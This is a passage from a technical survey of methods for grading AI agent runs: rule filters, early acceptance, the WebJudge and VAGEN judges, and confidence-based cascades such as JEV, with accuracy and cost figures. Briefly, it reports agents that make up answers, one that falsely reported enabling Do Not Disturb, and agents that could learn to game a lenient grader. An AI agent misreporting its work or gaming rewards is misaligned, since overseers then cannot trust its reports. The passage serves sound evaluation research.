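Early acceptance could help a strict judge more. If Opus 5.5 replaces GPT-4o and errors are independent, letting the rules accept runs first would raise F1 from 0.68 to 0.81. Using the rules as a filter before the judge would leave recall at only 30%. These figures are only a rough guide because the rules were measured on five benchmarks and the judge on three.

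As agents improve, a filter saves fewer judge calls, but early acceptance saves more. In the example, the filter saves 79% of calls and early acceptance saves 21%. If the agent succeeded in 90 of 100 runs, the filter would save 49% and early acceptance 51%.

Some benchmarks require both checks to pass. *CHI-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on healthcare workflows, counts a run as a success only if it satisfies both a deterministic check and a panel of model judges. The deterministic check reads the simulator's records instead of inferring the result from the wording of an answer. This removes one common cause of false rejections, though a check that is too narrow would still reject valid work.

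### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A filter should test a necessary condition, which every successful run meets, while a rule that accepts runs early should test a sufficient condition, which only successful runs meet. An exact match is closer to sufficient than to necessary, because an answer identical to the stored one is usually right, but a right answer can take many forms.

One question from a simulated shop's administration pages is "What are the top three best selling products in Jan. 2023?" A rule for early acceptance could require all three stored names and no others. A filter could instead pass to the judge any answer that contains at least one of the names, ignoring case and punctuation. The filter would let through an answer with one right product and two wrong ones, which the judge could then reject. But it would also reject a correct answer that abbreviated all three names,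 so a tester who expects abbreviations would have to loosen it further.

Another loose check, which needs no stored answer, is whether a run went over the step limit. Rosset and colleagues counted 707 AgentRewardBench runs that did, and experts had labeled 94% of them as failures. Rejecting all of these runs would save 54% of the judge calls but wrongly reject about 42 successful ones. If 32% of all 1,302 runs succeeded, that is about a tenth of the successes, far less than the 44% that the rules miss. The share would be larger if fewer runs succeeded.

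With GPT-4o as the judge, this filter would raise F1 from 0.759 to about 0.81 if the filter's errors were independent of the judge's. But GPT-4o may already reject most runs that ended without a result. If the filter prevented none of GPT-4o's false acceptances, F1 would drop to about 0.71. Like ProBench's first check, the filter can reject completed work.

### Accepting early in practice

*SearchArt* (2026) uses early acceptance to produce rewards for training search agents. A program first compares the agent's answer with the reference, using checks such as exact match, numerical consistency and equality of sets. If the answers match, the agent gets the full reward. If the program can't confirm the answer, for example because the agent used another name for the same person, a language model compares the two.

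In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) used human reviewers as the second stage to measure what the rules had missed. They ran GPT-5.5 on 165 web tasks in four settings, which varied the step limit and whether the agent received written guidance. The reviewers then examined the runs that the rules had rejected and changed a verdict only if the evidence showed that the agent had met the task's requirements.

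| Setting | Accepted by the rules | Added by reviewers | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps, no guidance | 49 | 9 | 58 |
| 15 steps, with guidance | 49 | 12 | 61 |
| 25 steps, no guidance | 43 | 14 | 57 |
| 25 steps, with guidance | 51 | 12 | 63 |

The rules had missed between 15.5% and 24.6% of the corrected successes. This share is much smaller than in AgentRewardBench, but the tasks, agents and reviewing standards all differ. Common causes of the misses were strict formatting, changes on the website that the rule didn't detect, and agents that reached the right result but ended the run in an incompatible way.

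The errors also distorted a comparison between settings. Without guidance, the agent seemed to complete six fewer tasks with a 25-step limit than with a 15-step limit. After the review, the difference was one task.

Reviewers had to examine 468 of the 660 runs to find these 47 successes, about one in ten. Early acceptance leaves mostly failures for the second stage, which makes a judge with mediocre precision less reliable. At its AgentRewardBench error rates, GPT-4o would have recovered about 39 of the 47 successes but also accepted about 71 failures. Opus 5.5, at its rates in Subramanian's test, would have recovered about 26 successes and accepted about 13 failures.

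Such a review raises F1 only if the acceptances it adds have a precision above half the current F1. If all 192 runs that the rules accepted were real successes, the rules alone had an F1 of 0.89, so the added acceptances needed a precision of at least 45%. GPT-4o's added acceptances would have a precision of about 35%, lowering F1 to 0.85, while Opus 5.5's would have about 67%, raising it to 0.93.

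Gan and colleagues didn't correct false acceptances, so their review could only raise the scores. In AgentRewardBench, about 16% of the runs that the rules accepted were failures, and a judge that reviews only rejections would never receive them. A tester who lets rules accept runs before the judge is called should therefore also have someone check a sample of the accepted runs.

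## Judges that work in stages: WebJudge and VAGEN

A model judge can also split its own work into stages. WebJudge puts every run through all its stages and uses the early ones to choose the screenshots for the final verdict. VAGEN stops once it has enough evidence, so it can accept or reject a run before the last stage.

### How WebJudge selects screenshots

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, developed WebJudge for Online-Mind2Web, their benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Fixed rules age quickly on such sites. When the team checked 650 tasks from the older Mind2Web dataset, 47% were either no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions. Model judges have a different problem. A judge that receives only the last screenshot misses the steps in between, but Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, often produces more than 100 screenshots per run, which is too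 many for a single call. WebJudge therefore works as follows:

1. A model lists the task's key points from the instruction alone. It may include only requirements that the instruction states. A word such as "cheapest" becomes a requirement to sort the results.
2. The model looks at each screenshot separately, describes it, and scores its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps the screenshots that score 3 or more.
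3. The model receives the instruction, the key points, the kept screenshots with the reasons for their scores, and the full list of actions. It then returns a verdict of success or failure.

WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer because agents often make things up. One agent was asked to find Nissan and Honda cars near Kentwood, Michigan, but listed cars in Wisconsin and California. Xue and colleagues found that such answers misled the WebVoyager judge, which reads them. But because WebJudge ignores the answer, it can't catch an agent that opens the right page and then reports the wrong fact from it.

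The prompt for the final verdict sets strict rules for filters. If the user wants items under $50 and the agent filters for items under $25, the run fails. It also fails if the agent types all the requirements into the search bar instead of using the site's filters. An agent that finds the cheapest mouse by reading every price would therefore usually fail too. The benchmark's prompt makes an exception when the page already shows all the available items.

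### Why selecting evidence adds model calls

WebJudge's first two steps discard screenshots but never reject a run, so a run with n screenshots always takes n + 2 model calls. The successful Temu run has six screenshots and would take eight calls, whereas a judge that receives the whole run at once makes one. The price differs by less than the number of calls does, because each scoring call contains a single image. But WebJudge processes every screenshot once and the kept ones twice, so selecting screenshots shortens the final call without reducing the total work.

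Discarding a screenshot is also less final than rejecting a run, because the judge still has the list of actions and the other screenshots and may reach the right verdict anyway. But the judge may reject a good run if the discarded screenshot held the only proof of success, or accept a bad one if the screenshot showed the agent undoing its own work. The model scores each screenshot without the earlier ones, so it can't detect that a filter applied earlier has disappeared.

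A tester could put a word filter in front of WebJudge and save n + 2 calls on each run the filter rejects. At one cent per call, judging a run with 30 screenshots costs 32 cents. The filter from the worked example rejects 36.8% of runs, so its savings would cover one dollar of annotation after nine runs of a task. With a judge that makes one call, that would take about 270 runs.

Xue and colleagues reduced the cost another way, by fine-tuning a small open model, WebJudge-7B, to describe and score the screenshots. A larger model still lists the key points and gives the verdict, so the tester pays for only two calls to it per run, however long the run is.

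### Agreement with people

To test WebJudge, at least two people labeled every run from six web agents, and a third resolved any disagreement. The table gives the share of WebJudge's verdicts that matched the human labels. In the last column, WebJudge-7B scored the screenshots and OpenAI's o4-mini handled the other steps.

| Agent | Success rate (human) | GPT-4o | o4-mini | WebJudge-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
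| SeeAct | 30.7% | 86.7% | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 86.0% | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 81.4% | 89.3% | 88.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 86.3% | 87.0% | 89.7% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 79.1% | 82.3% | 84.3% |
| Operator | 61.3% | 81.8% | 83.7% | 86.3% |
| Average | 39.2% | 83.6% | 85.7% | 87.0% |

A grader that rejected every run would have agreed with people 61% of the time on average. WebJudge does much better, but agreement alone doesn't reveal which errors it makes. Xue and colleagues also report the success rate that WebJudge gave each agent, and from this one can work out the rest:

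false acceptances + false rejections = 1 − agreement

false acceptances − false rejections = WebJudge's success rate − human success rate

with all terms as shares of runs. Averaged over the six agents, GPT-4o wrongly accepted 12.1% of runs and wrongly rejected 4.3%. For o4-mini the figures were 5.3% and 9.1%. GPT-4o therefore had a precision of about 74% and a recall of 89%, while o4-mini had 85% and 77%. Both have an F1 of about 0.81, so o4-mini's higher agreement mostly reflects a stricter judge on a set where most runs failed. WebJudge-7B reached about 0.83.

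Selecting screenshots helped most with the two strongest agents. Xue and colleagues compared WebJudge with Autonomous Evaluation, a judge that receives the actions but only the last screenshot. With o4-mini as the backbone, WebJudge agreed with people an average of 87.0% of the time on the first four agents in the table, and Autonomous Evaluation 83.9%. On Claude Computer Use 3.7 and Operator, WebJudge averaged 83.0% and Autonomous Evaluation 70.7%. A likely reason is that Operator's runs are long, so the last screenshot covers a smaller part of what the agent did.

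Xue and colleagues found that WebJudge's agreement for Operator stayed relatively high even at 80 actions. *GUIDE* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) later tested WebJudge on 932 runs from an e-commerce platform and found it less accurate on long runs. It was right on 90.5% of all runs and 92.9% of those with fewer than ten steps, but only 75.0% of those with 50 to 80 steps. The reported percentages imply that this longest group had 44 runs, of which eight succeeded. WebJudge was right on 33 of them, fewer than the 36 it would have gotten right by rejecting every run.

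GUIDE, Zhai and colleagues' method, was right on 41 of the 44. It divides the run into subtasks using only the text of the actions, judges each subtask with its own screenshots, and then has a model weigh those judgments to grade the whole run. Their runs averaged about 3.5 subtasks, so GUIDE makes five or six calls per run, compared with about 20 for WebJudge, though most of GUIDE's calls contain several images. When Zhai and colleagues replaced the final model with a rule that fails the run if any subtask fails, recall dropped from 93.6% to 69.3%, because agents sometimes fail a subtask and then recover. SPA-Bench grades its cross-app tasks by a similar rule.

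### Higher precision, lower recall on AgentRewardBench

Xue and colleagues also tested WebJudge on AgentRewardBench and emphasized its precision. The recall figures in their appendix lead to a more mixed conclusion:

| Grader | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 0.671 |
| GPT-4o, one call | 69.8% | 83.1% | 0.759 |
| WebJudge with GPT-4o | 73.7% | 71.2% | 0.724 |
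| WebJudge-7B with GPT-4o | 75.7% | 58.0% | 0.656 |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 82.0% | 47.8% | 0.604 |

With the same version of GPT-4o, WebJudge had about four points more precision than the one-call judge but twelve points less recall. In a sample of 100 runs where 32 succeeded, it would accept 3.4 fewer failed runs and 3.8 fewer successful ones, so its F1 would be lower. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stages, because the one-call judge read a text version of the page while WebJudge used screenshots.

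With o4-mini, WebJudge is nearly as precise as the fixed rules and misses even more successes. On WorkArena++, it recognized only 17.3% of the successful runs. Xue and colleagues attribute this to overly strict criteria. The prompt they used here treats repeated actions without a visible result as a failure, which may account for some of the missed successes. With the same o4-mini backbone, GUIDE reached higher precision (86.7%) than WebJudge, but Zhai and colleagues don't give its recall on this benchmark.

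### VAGEN: looking further only when necessary

VAGEN is the grading method proposed in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, the source of the audit of desktop scripts described earlier. It uses an agent as the judge. Before grading starts, a model condenses the run into one sentence per step. It keeps what the original agent observed and did, and leaves out its plans. The verifier, as the paper calls the judging agent, then works in up to three stages:

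1. It reads the instruction and the summary and looks at the last screenshot. If the evidence is clear, it gives a verdict without using any tools.
2. If not, it chooses earlier screenshots to inspect, guided by the summary.
3. If the screenshots don't settle the question, it operates the computer itself. It can click through the interface, run shell commands or execute Python code. On phones, it can use only the interface.

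Each verdict comes with a confidence rating of low, medium or high. One version of the verifier's prompt suggests this order, while another requires it and has the verifier stop once it has enough evidence.

One task was to switch an Ubuntu computer to Do Not Disturb mode. The agent opened the notification panel and tried to click the switch, but the panel closed, and the agent reported success. The verifier inspected the two relevant screenshots and couldn't tell whether the switch had moved. It then looked at the live desktop, where a notification was still showing, so it opened the panel and found the switch off. After confirming this with shell commands, it rejected the run with high confidence. Neither a word filter nor WebJudge could have found this evidence, because no screenshot in the run contained it.

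The main test used 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld-Verified, with runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker agent. Every grading method used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its backbone. Against human labels, VAGEN was right on 92.9% of Claude's runs and 93.4% of UI-TARS's. The best alternatives, which received the last 15 screenshots, reached 84.7% and 86.7%. For UI-TARS, the reported percentages correspond to these counts:

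| | Graded as success | Graded as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Really succeeded (111) | 100 | 11 |
| Really failed (250) | 13 | 237 |

For these human labels, the annotators reviewed only the runs that the benchmark's scripts had rejected, on the assumption that the scripts never accept a failure. Any failure that the scripts did accept therefore still counts as a success. Measured against the scripts' verdicts, VAGEN's accuracy was 83.1% and 85.0%. On AndroidWorld, where the verifier had no shell or Python, its accuracy was 93.1% and 92.2%, about three to five points better than the best alternative.

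### What VAGEN's stages settle and cost

*Agentic Reward Modeling* doesn't report what share of runs the verifier settled at each stage, but its step counts limit how many could have ended at the first. The verifier may take up to 30 steps per run and averaged 17.4 for Claude's runs. If a first-stage verdict takes one step, at most 43% of these runs ended there, and only if all the others used the full 30 steps. For UI-TARS, whose runs averaged 15.3 verifier steps, the limit is 51%. The true shares are probably much lower.

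The paper measures resource use in steps, screenshots and output tokens, the units of text a model generates. This table compares VAGEN with two reduced versions of it and with ZeroGUI, the judge that receives only screenshots. The accuracy figures use the scripts' verdicts, and the resource columns are for Claude's runs.

| Method | Accuracy, Claude | Accuracy, UI-TARS | Steps | Screenshots | Output tokens |
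|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAGEN | 83.1% | 85.0% | 17.4 | 11.9 | 1,218 |
| VAGEN without the staged order | 80.8% | 82.5% | 16.7 | 13.4 | 1,137 |
| VAGEN without interaction | 78.5% | 79.2% | 6.4 | 5.4 | 532 |
| ZeroGUI | 77.2% | 78.9% | – | 14.1 | 832 |

Without interaction, the verifier has only the summary and the screenshots it chooses to inspect. In that setting, it was about as accurate as ZeroGUI while using roughly 40% as many images. This may be the paper's most useful result for testers who have only stored runs. Interaction added about five points of accuracy and eleven steps per run.

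The order of the stages made less difference. When the verifier could use its tools in any order, its accuracy fell by about 2.5 points, or eight or nine runs per agent. It looked at slightly more screenshots but took slightly fewer steps on Claude's runs. Letting the verifier stop early therefore saved little work here, probably because it seldom did so.

The screenshot counts also make VAGEN look cheaper than it is. The verifier's starting prompt contains a screenshot, which the model receives again at each step. Counting it every time would give at least 17 images over 17 steps, so the average of 11.9 must count each image once. The price depends on how the provider charges for repeated input. The tester also has to keep the computer as the agent left it or restore that state from a snapshot, which takes time and storage.

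### The risk of accepting early

Unlike a filter that only rejects, VAGEN's first stage can add false acceptances, because it can also accept runs, and the later stages never examine those runs:

share of failures accepted = share accepted at once + share continued × share of those accepted later

Later stages can reduce only the second term, however good they are. In the worked example with 600 failed runs and 400 successes, a first stage that immediately accepted 5% of the failures would make 30 false acceptances. Precision then couldn't exceed about 93%, even if every later verdict were correct. The first stage can also reject runs immediately, so its false rejections can be final too.

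In the Do Not Disturb run, for example, a summary might record that the agent clicked the switch, and the last screenshot showed an ordinary desktop. A less careful verifier could have accepted this as a completed task. The summary comes from the agent's own account of what it saw and did, so it can repeat the agent's false claims.

Results for another judge in the test, from the web-agent training method WebRL, indicate roughly how reliable such evidence is. Like VAGEN's first stage, this judge receives little more than the last screenshot and the list of actions, but it has to decide every run from them. Of the runs it accepted, 91.6% of Claude's and 76.6% of UI-TARS's were actual successes. VAGEN can postpone unclear cases, so its immediate acceptances should be more reliable, but the paper doesn't report their accuracy separately.

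In training, these errors could also become more common. If the first stage accepts certain screens too easily, the agent is rewarded for ending on them and may learn to do so more often. A tester could allow the first stage only to reject runs, but it would then save little when the agent is strong.

### How training pipelines order their checks

Developers who collect runs as training data also combine model judges with checks that take little compute. They can tolerate losing some successful runs, since wrongly rejecting a run makes the dataset smaller but doesn't lower an agent's reported score.

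Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use this freedom in *HyperTool*. Their agents write code that calls tools, such as a map service that returns travel times, rather than operating screens. A first check removes runs with malformed code, missing tool calls or errors that the agent never resolved. GPT-4o then judges several times whether each remaining run's tool results support its final answer, and the pipeline keeps the run only if most verdicts are positive. This produced 10,422 training runs.

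Both checks were necessary. A small model trained on the filtered runs solved 33.3% of the tasks in a tool-use benchmark, compared with 9.9% before training. Removing the check for execution errors lowered the result to 18.1%, and removing the judge instead lowered it to 21.1%. The error check may still be needed because the judge is instructed to ignore earlier attempts that the agent abandoned or corrected, so a run with broken code can pass if its final answer is sound. A model trained on that run would learn to imitate the broken code.

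Du and colleagues didn't test the opposite order or report how many judge calls the first check saved. As with the two COVID-19 tests, the order should affect only the cost. Running the simpler check first saves several calls for each run it removes, because the judge would otherwise vote several times on that run.

The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group's Venus Team, describes a pipeline for agents that operate phones, browsers and desktops. Fixed rules check outcomes that a program can read precisely, such as file contents and settings. For open-ended tasks, the team added a model check of the whole run:

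1. A model extracts key points from the task.
2. The pipeline divides the run into windows of a fixed size and marks the agent's clicks in red.
3. Models judge in parallel which key points each window satisfies.
4. Hard rules decide the clear cases. A model decides the ambiguous ones, using the findings from the windows, the last screenshot and information about how the run ended.
5. The pipeline writes a report with the verdict and supporting screenshots.

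Here the hard rules come after most of the model calls, so they can save only the final one. SPA-Bench uses the reverse order.

The check sorts runs into completed, partial, infeasible and failed. For example, a run counts as partial if the agent has to publish a post in a group but runs out of steps after filling in the text. The team uses these categories to select data, not directly as training labels. Completed runs become candidates for training, while partial ones go to a review queue, where the team can shorten or continue them, so a run wrongly marked as partial is not necessarily lost. The check also covers runs that timed out, which ProBench would reject without calling a judge.

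The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report*, where it describes the method, doesn't compare this order with any other or give the share of runs that the hard rules settle. The savings from this order therefore remain unmeasured in either training pipeline.

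## Escalating only uncertain verdicts: Trust or Escalate and JEV

A tester can also avoid calls to an expensive judge without listing key elements. In confidence-based escalation, a cheap model judges every item and gives each verdict a confidence score. If the score reaches a threshold, the verdict is final. Otherwise the item goes to a stronger judge, whose verdict replaces the cheap one. Researchers call this a cascade and the stronger judge the fallback. The cheap judge can save calls by accepting runs as well as by rejecting them, whereas a word filter saves calls only by rejecting runs.

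The method works only if confidence tends to be low when the cheap judge is wrong. Studies measure this with expected calibration error and AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a judge's confidence and its accuracy. It is zero if verdicts given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and the same holds at every other level. AUROC is the chance that a random correct verdict has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect.

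AUROC matters more than calibration for escalation. A judge that gives every verdict 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so no confidence threshold can separate its mistakes from its correct verdicts.

### Confidence from simulated annotators

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, applied the idea to deciding which of two texts people prefer, a common task in evaluating chatbots. The two simple confidence scores they tried first were the probability that the model assigned to its answer and the number it wrote when asked how confident it was. Both were far too high. On one dataset, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on 72% of pairs, and its calibration error was about 0.22 with either score.

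Their alternative, "simulated annotators", works as follows:

1. For each of up to five human annotators, take up to five examples of that person's preferences.
2. Prompt the model once per annotator, with that annotator's examples, and record the probability of each answer.
3. Average the probabilities over the prompts. The answer with the higher average is the verdict, and the average is its confidence.

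When the simulated annotators disagree, the average moves toward 50%. For GPT-4-turbo, using simulated annotators reduced the calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72. But when Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' preferences with random ones, the calibration error was only 0.113. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore did not depend on what the annotators preferred, and may come from averaging over several prompts.

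### What the guarantee of human agreement covers

The user chooses a tolerated rate of disagreement with people, α, and a tolerated risk that the method misses this target, δ. Jung and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(verdict matches the human majority, given confidence ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − α

The probability 1 − δ refers to the random choice of the human-labeled calibration set. With α and δ both at 10%, at least nine in ten calibration sets should produce a threshold at which 90% or more of the accepted verdicts match the human majority.

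To find the threshold, the program starts near 1 and works down. At each value, it counts how many calibration verdicts reach the threshold and how many of those contradict the human label. It then uses the binomial distribution to calculate an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate. The program stops when the bound exceeds α and keeps the last threshold that met the target.

Suppose 200 verdicts reach a threshold and 12 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 6% and the bound is about 9%, so the program can lower the threshold. The next threshold admits 50 more verdicts, nine of them wrong. The observed error rate is now 8.4%, still below 10%, but the bound is about 11%, so the program returns to the previous threshold. In 1,000 random splits of a dataset of summaries, a GPT-4-turbo threshold chosen from the observed rate alone met a 90% target in only 47.5% of splits.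 The cascade with confidence bounds met it in 90.8%.

In a cascade, the program sets a separate threshold for each judge, using only the calibration items that earlier judges escalated. It also divides δ equally among the judges. The disagreement rate of the whole cascade is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so it stays within α if each judge's rate does.

If the last judge's confidence is also below its threshold, the item gets no verdict and the guarantee doesn't cover it. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, where GPT-4-turbo alone agreed with people 77.8% of the time, a cascade with an 85% agreement target gave verdicts on only 63% of pairs. A benchmark that needs a grade for every run would have to send items without verdicts to people.

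The models in these tests (Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo) are long out of date, but the results still show how much simulating annotators can add to the cost. With one simulated annotator, the cascade's OpenAI fees were 66% of the price of one GPT-4-turbo call per pair. With five, they were 285%, and the share of pairs with a verdict rose by only 2.3 percentage points. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) replaced the simulated annotators with a learned confidence score, which met the agreement target more often on four datasets.

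The guarantee assumes that the calibration items are independent draws from the same population as the new ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on answers from one set of chatbots and grading answers from another, and still met their targets in more than 90% of splits. Agent runs could violate the assumption more seriously, because repeated runs of one task are not independent and an agent in training produces different kinds of runs every week.

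The method also relies on disagreement generally becoming more common as confidence falls. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) reports that this pattern does not hold when a judge must choose among more than a few answers. A verdict of success or failure has only two options, so the pattern is more likely to hold.

For agent runs, a larger problem is that the guarantee treats false acceptances and false rejections alike. If 90% of runs failed, a judge that confidently rejected every run would meet a 90% target without recognizing any successes. A tester could avoid this by calibrating the success verdicts separately, because the guarantee would then set a minimum for their precision. *E-valuator* (2025) has a guarantee designed for agent runs, but it limits only how often a grader flags a successful run as a failure, not how often it accepts a failed run.

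### JEV as the cheap judge

JEV is a commercial model that TypeSafe introduced in September 2026 and calls a decision model. Given a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, it returns a probability for each answer without generating text. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested it at Carnegie Mellon University as the first stage of a cascade, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the fallback. OpenAI provided credits for using its models.

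In their test, JEV cost about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments and GPT-6 about 12 dollars. JEV's confidence is the probability of its most likely answer. Since the order of two texts can affect a judge's verdict, JEV compared each pair in both orders, and the program averaged the probabilities. Grading a single agent run, rather than comparing two, wouldn't need this second call. If the averaged confidence was at least 0.9, JEV's verdict stood. Otherwise GPT-6 judged the pair without being given JEV's answer.

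Li and colleagues chose the 0.9 threshold using 96 labeled pairs and applied it to 1,610 others. These came from RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and JudgeBench, where the judge must find the objectively correct answer. They later ran the cascade live on two new sets of pairs that also test correctness, setting a separate threshold for each set using 100 labeled pairs from it.

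| Pairs | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Share of GPT-6's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| Both (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41.4% |
| Live test, PPE (400) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| Live test, JudgeBench's Claude pairs (170) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89.4% | 91.0% |

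On the 1,610 pairs, the cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 at 41% of its fee. All of that gain came from RewardBench, and wrong labels may explain some of it. A team member who examined disputed RewardBench items without seeing the labels or the judges' answers sided with GPT-6 on 17 of the 29 items where the two judges disagreed, and with JEV on five. The live test, in which the cascade matched GPT-6, is better evidence because Li and colleagues fixed the procedure in advance and chose tasks at which JEV is weak. The cascade compensated for that weakness by escalating 74% of the pairs, so it saved only a quarter of GPT-6's fee.

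Subramanian found a similar pattern with newer decision models and Claude Opus 5.5 as the fallback. On pairs that test instruction following, a cascade matched Opus 5.5 while escalating 17% of items. On JudgeBench, the best cascade escalated 60% of items and scored about two points below Opus 5.5.

### How many labels a threshold needs

Li and colleagues' original rule was to use the most permissive threshold at which the cascade scored no more than two points below the fallback on the labeled pairs. This worked with GPT-6 as the fallback, but with GPT-5.6 Sol it gave a threshold of 0.7, and the cascade scored 4.8 points below the fallback on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 labeled pairs came from JudgeBench.

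In simulations, thresholds chosen this way lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of cases, regardless of the number of labels. For the live test, Li and colleagues therefore required even a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points. With about 100 labels, this reduced the failure rate to about 5%. Setting a separate threshold for each benchmark reduced it to under 1%.

For agent runs, this suggests calibrating the threshold separately for phone tasks and web tasks, and perhaps also for tasks that end in an answer and tasks that change a setting. A single threshold could look safe because most of the labeled runs were easy.

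### Errors made with high confidence

JEV was about as accurate as GPT-6 when it could read the verdict directly from the text, for instance when checking an answer against supplied evidence. It was less accurate when the verdict required reasoning, as on logic puzzles, where it was right 68% of the time compared with 96% for GPT-6. Many of these errors had low confidence, so the cascade could correct them.

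Confidence was less useful when the worse answer was written more elaborately. The AUROC was 0.76 on such pairs, compared with 0.84 when both answers had the same style.

It failed on 200 general chatbot responses that the judges had to check for false statements without any reference text. JEV agreed with the human labels 53.5% of the time, yet its average confidence was 0.91 and its AUROC was 0.498. A stronger judge would not have solved the problem, since GPT-5.4 agreed with the labels only 56.0% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.96.

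A cascade with a weak first judge may save almost nothing, even if it remains accurate. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), an open decision model agreed with the strong judge on only 34% to 66% of items. To keep at least 97% of the strong judge's accuracy, the cascade had to escalate 92% to 100% of items.

### Savings without better verdicts

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, are less optimistic about accuracy. They had JEV and three lower-priced language models grade texts against written criteria, such as whether a chatbot's reply was interesting or a chemistry answer mentioned a required fact. The 5,003 judgments came from nine human-labeled sets, which they call panels. They calculated how cascades with JEV as the first stage would have performed, choosing each threshold on half the data and testing it on the other half.

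On seven of the nine panels, a cascade could match the best language model at less than half its cost. When the language models graded all the criteria for a text in one call, which is cheaper, a cascade could do this on only four panels. The cascades were less accurate than the best single judge on six panels, by 0.1 to 7.3 points, and their largest gain over it was 1.5 points. The best single judge could be JEV itself with a different answer format, as it was on the panel with the 7.3-point deficit.

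A cascade can be more accurate than its fallback only if the cheap judge keeps some items that it gets right and the fallback would have gotten wrong. There were few such items, because the language models repeated 96% of JEV's most confident errors, about twice as many as expected if their errors were independent. Using each company's more expensive model as the fallback did not help much. No cascade scored more than 1.7 points above the best single judge from either price level.

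Rao and Callison-Burch mostly used subjective ratings as labels and inexpensive language models as fallbacks, while Li and colleagues used GPT-6 as the fallback and included many questions with a correct answer. Even so, Li and colleagues' cascade beat GPT-6 only on RewardBench, so both studies support using escalation to save money but give little reason to expect better verdicts from it.

### When another stage helps

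Bouchard derived a formula for how much a confidence score contributes to a cascade. Let A be the cheap model's accuracy and B the fallback's. Averaged over all possible escalation rates, the gain in accuracy over escalating the same number of items at random is

A(1 − A)(own AUROC − 0.5) − B(1 − B)(fallback AUROC − 0.5)

Both AUROCs measure how well the cheap model's confidence separates correct answers from errors. The own AUROC uses the cheap model's answers, and the fallback AUROC uses the fallback's.

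Suppose the cheap model is right on 80% of items, the fallback is right on 90%, and the own AUROC is 0.8. If the cheap model's confidence is unrelated to the fallback's errors, the average gain is 4.8 points. If both models find the same items hard, giving a fallback AUROC of 0.7, the gain drops to 3.0 points. The cascade then sends the fallback many items that it will also get wrong, so a high own AUROC doesn't ensure a good cascade.

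The same problem limits longer cascades. A third model rarely helped in Bouchard's experiments, and the average gain from extra models never exceeded 0.43 points. Longer cascades often looked better on the data used to choose them, but the advantage mostly disappeared on new questions. These experiments used only models, and a person at the last stage might easily judge some cases that every model finds hard.

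### Compared with a word filter

The earlier worked example had 1,000 runs, of which 400 succeeded, and a judge that accepted 95% of successes and 15% of failures. Suppose a cheap judge replaces the word filter. It confidently accepts 50% of the successes and 3% of the failures, confidently rejects 3% of the successes and 65% of the failures, and escalates the rest. These rates are invented, and the results assume that the two stages err independently.

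| | Calls to the strong judge | Correct acceptances | False acceptances | F1 | Calls if 900 runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong judge alone | 1,000 | 380 | 90 | 0.874 | 1,000 |
| Word filter first | 632 | 372.4 | 36 | 0.921 | 922 |
| Cheap judge first | 380 | 378.6 | 46.8 | 0.917 | 455 |

The largest difference is in the last column. Unlike a word filter, a cheap judge can settle obvious successes as well as obvious failures. In this example, it therefore still avoids more than half of the calls when 90% of runs succeed.

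Recall can also rise, which is impossible with a filter. Here the cheap judge accepts 10 successes that the strong judge would have rejected, although it also rejects about 11 that the strong judge would have accepted. It also accepts some failures that the strong judge would have rejected, and the strong judge can't correct these errors because they aren't escalated.

Errors that both stages share do less harm in a cascade than with a word filter. If the strong judge would have agreed with every confident verdict, the cascade gives the same grades as the strong judge, with an F1 of 0.874, using 380 calls instead of 1,000. With the word filter, F1 fell to 0.864 when the filter removed none of the judge's false acceptances.

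Escalation also needs no annotation for each task, but it does need human-graded runs to set the threshold. At the assumed price of one dollar per human verdict, grading 100 runs costs as much as writing key elements for 100 tasks. Escalation's cost advantage grows with the number of tasks, but the tester may need new human verdicts when the agent or the apps change.

A filter's mistakes are easier to trace than JEV's, since anyone can look up which word was missing. JEV returns only probabilities, so a person checking a wrong verdict has no explanation to examine.

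### What is known about agent runs

None of these studies tested a cascade on agent runs. Jung and colleagues compared pairs of texts, Li and colleagues judged finished outputs, Rao and Callison-Burch graded texts against criteria, and Bouchard used questions and coding problems. Li and colleagues list long agent records among the cases they did not test.

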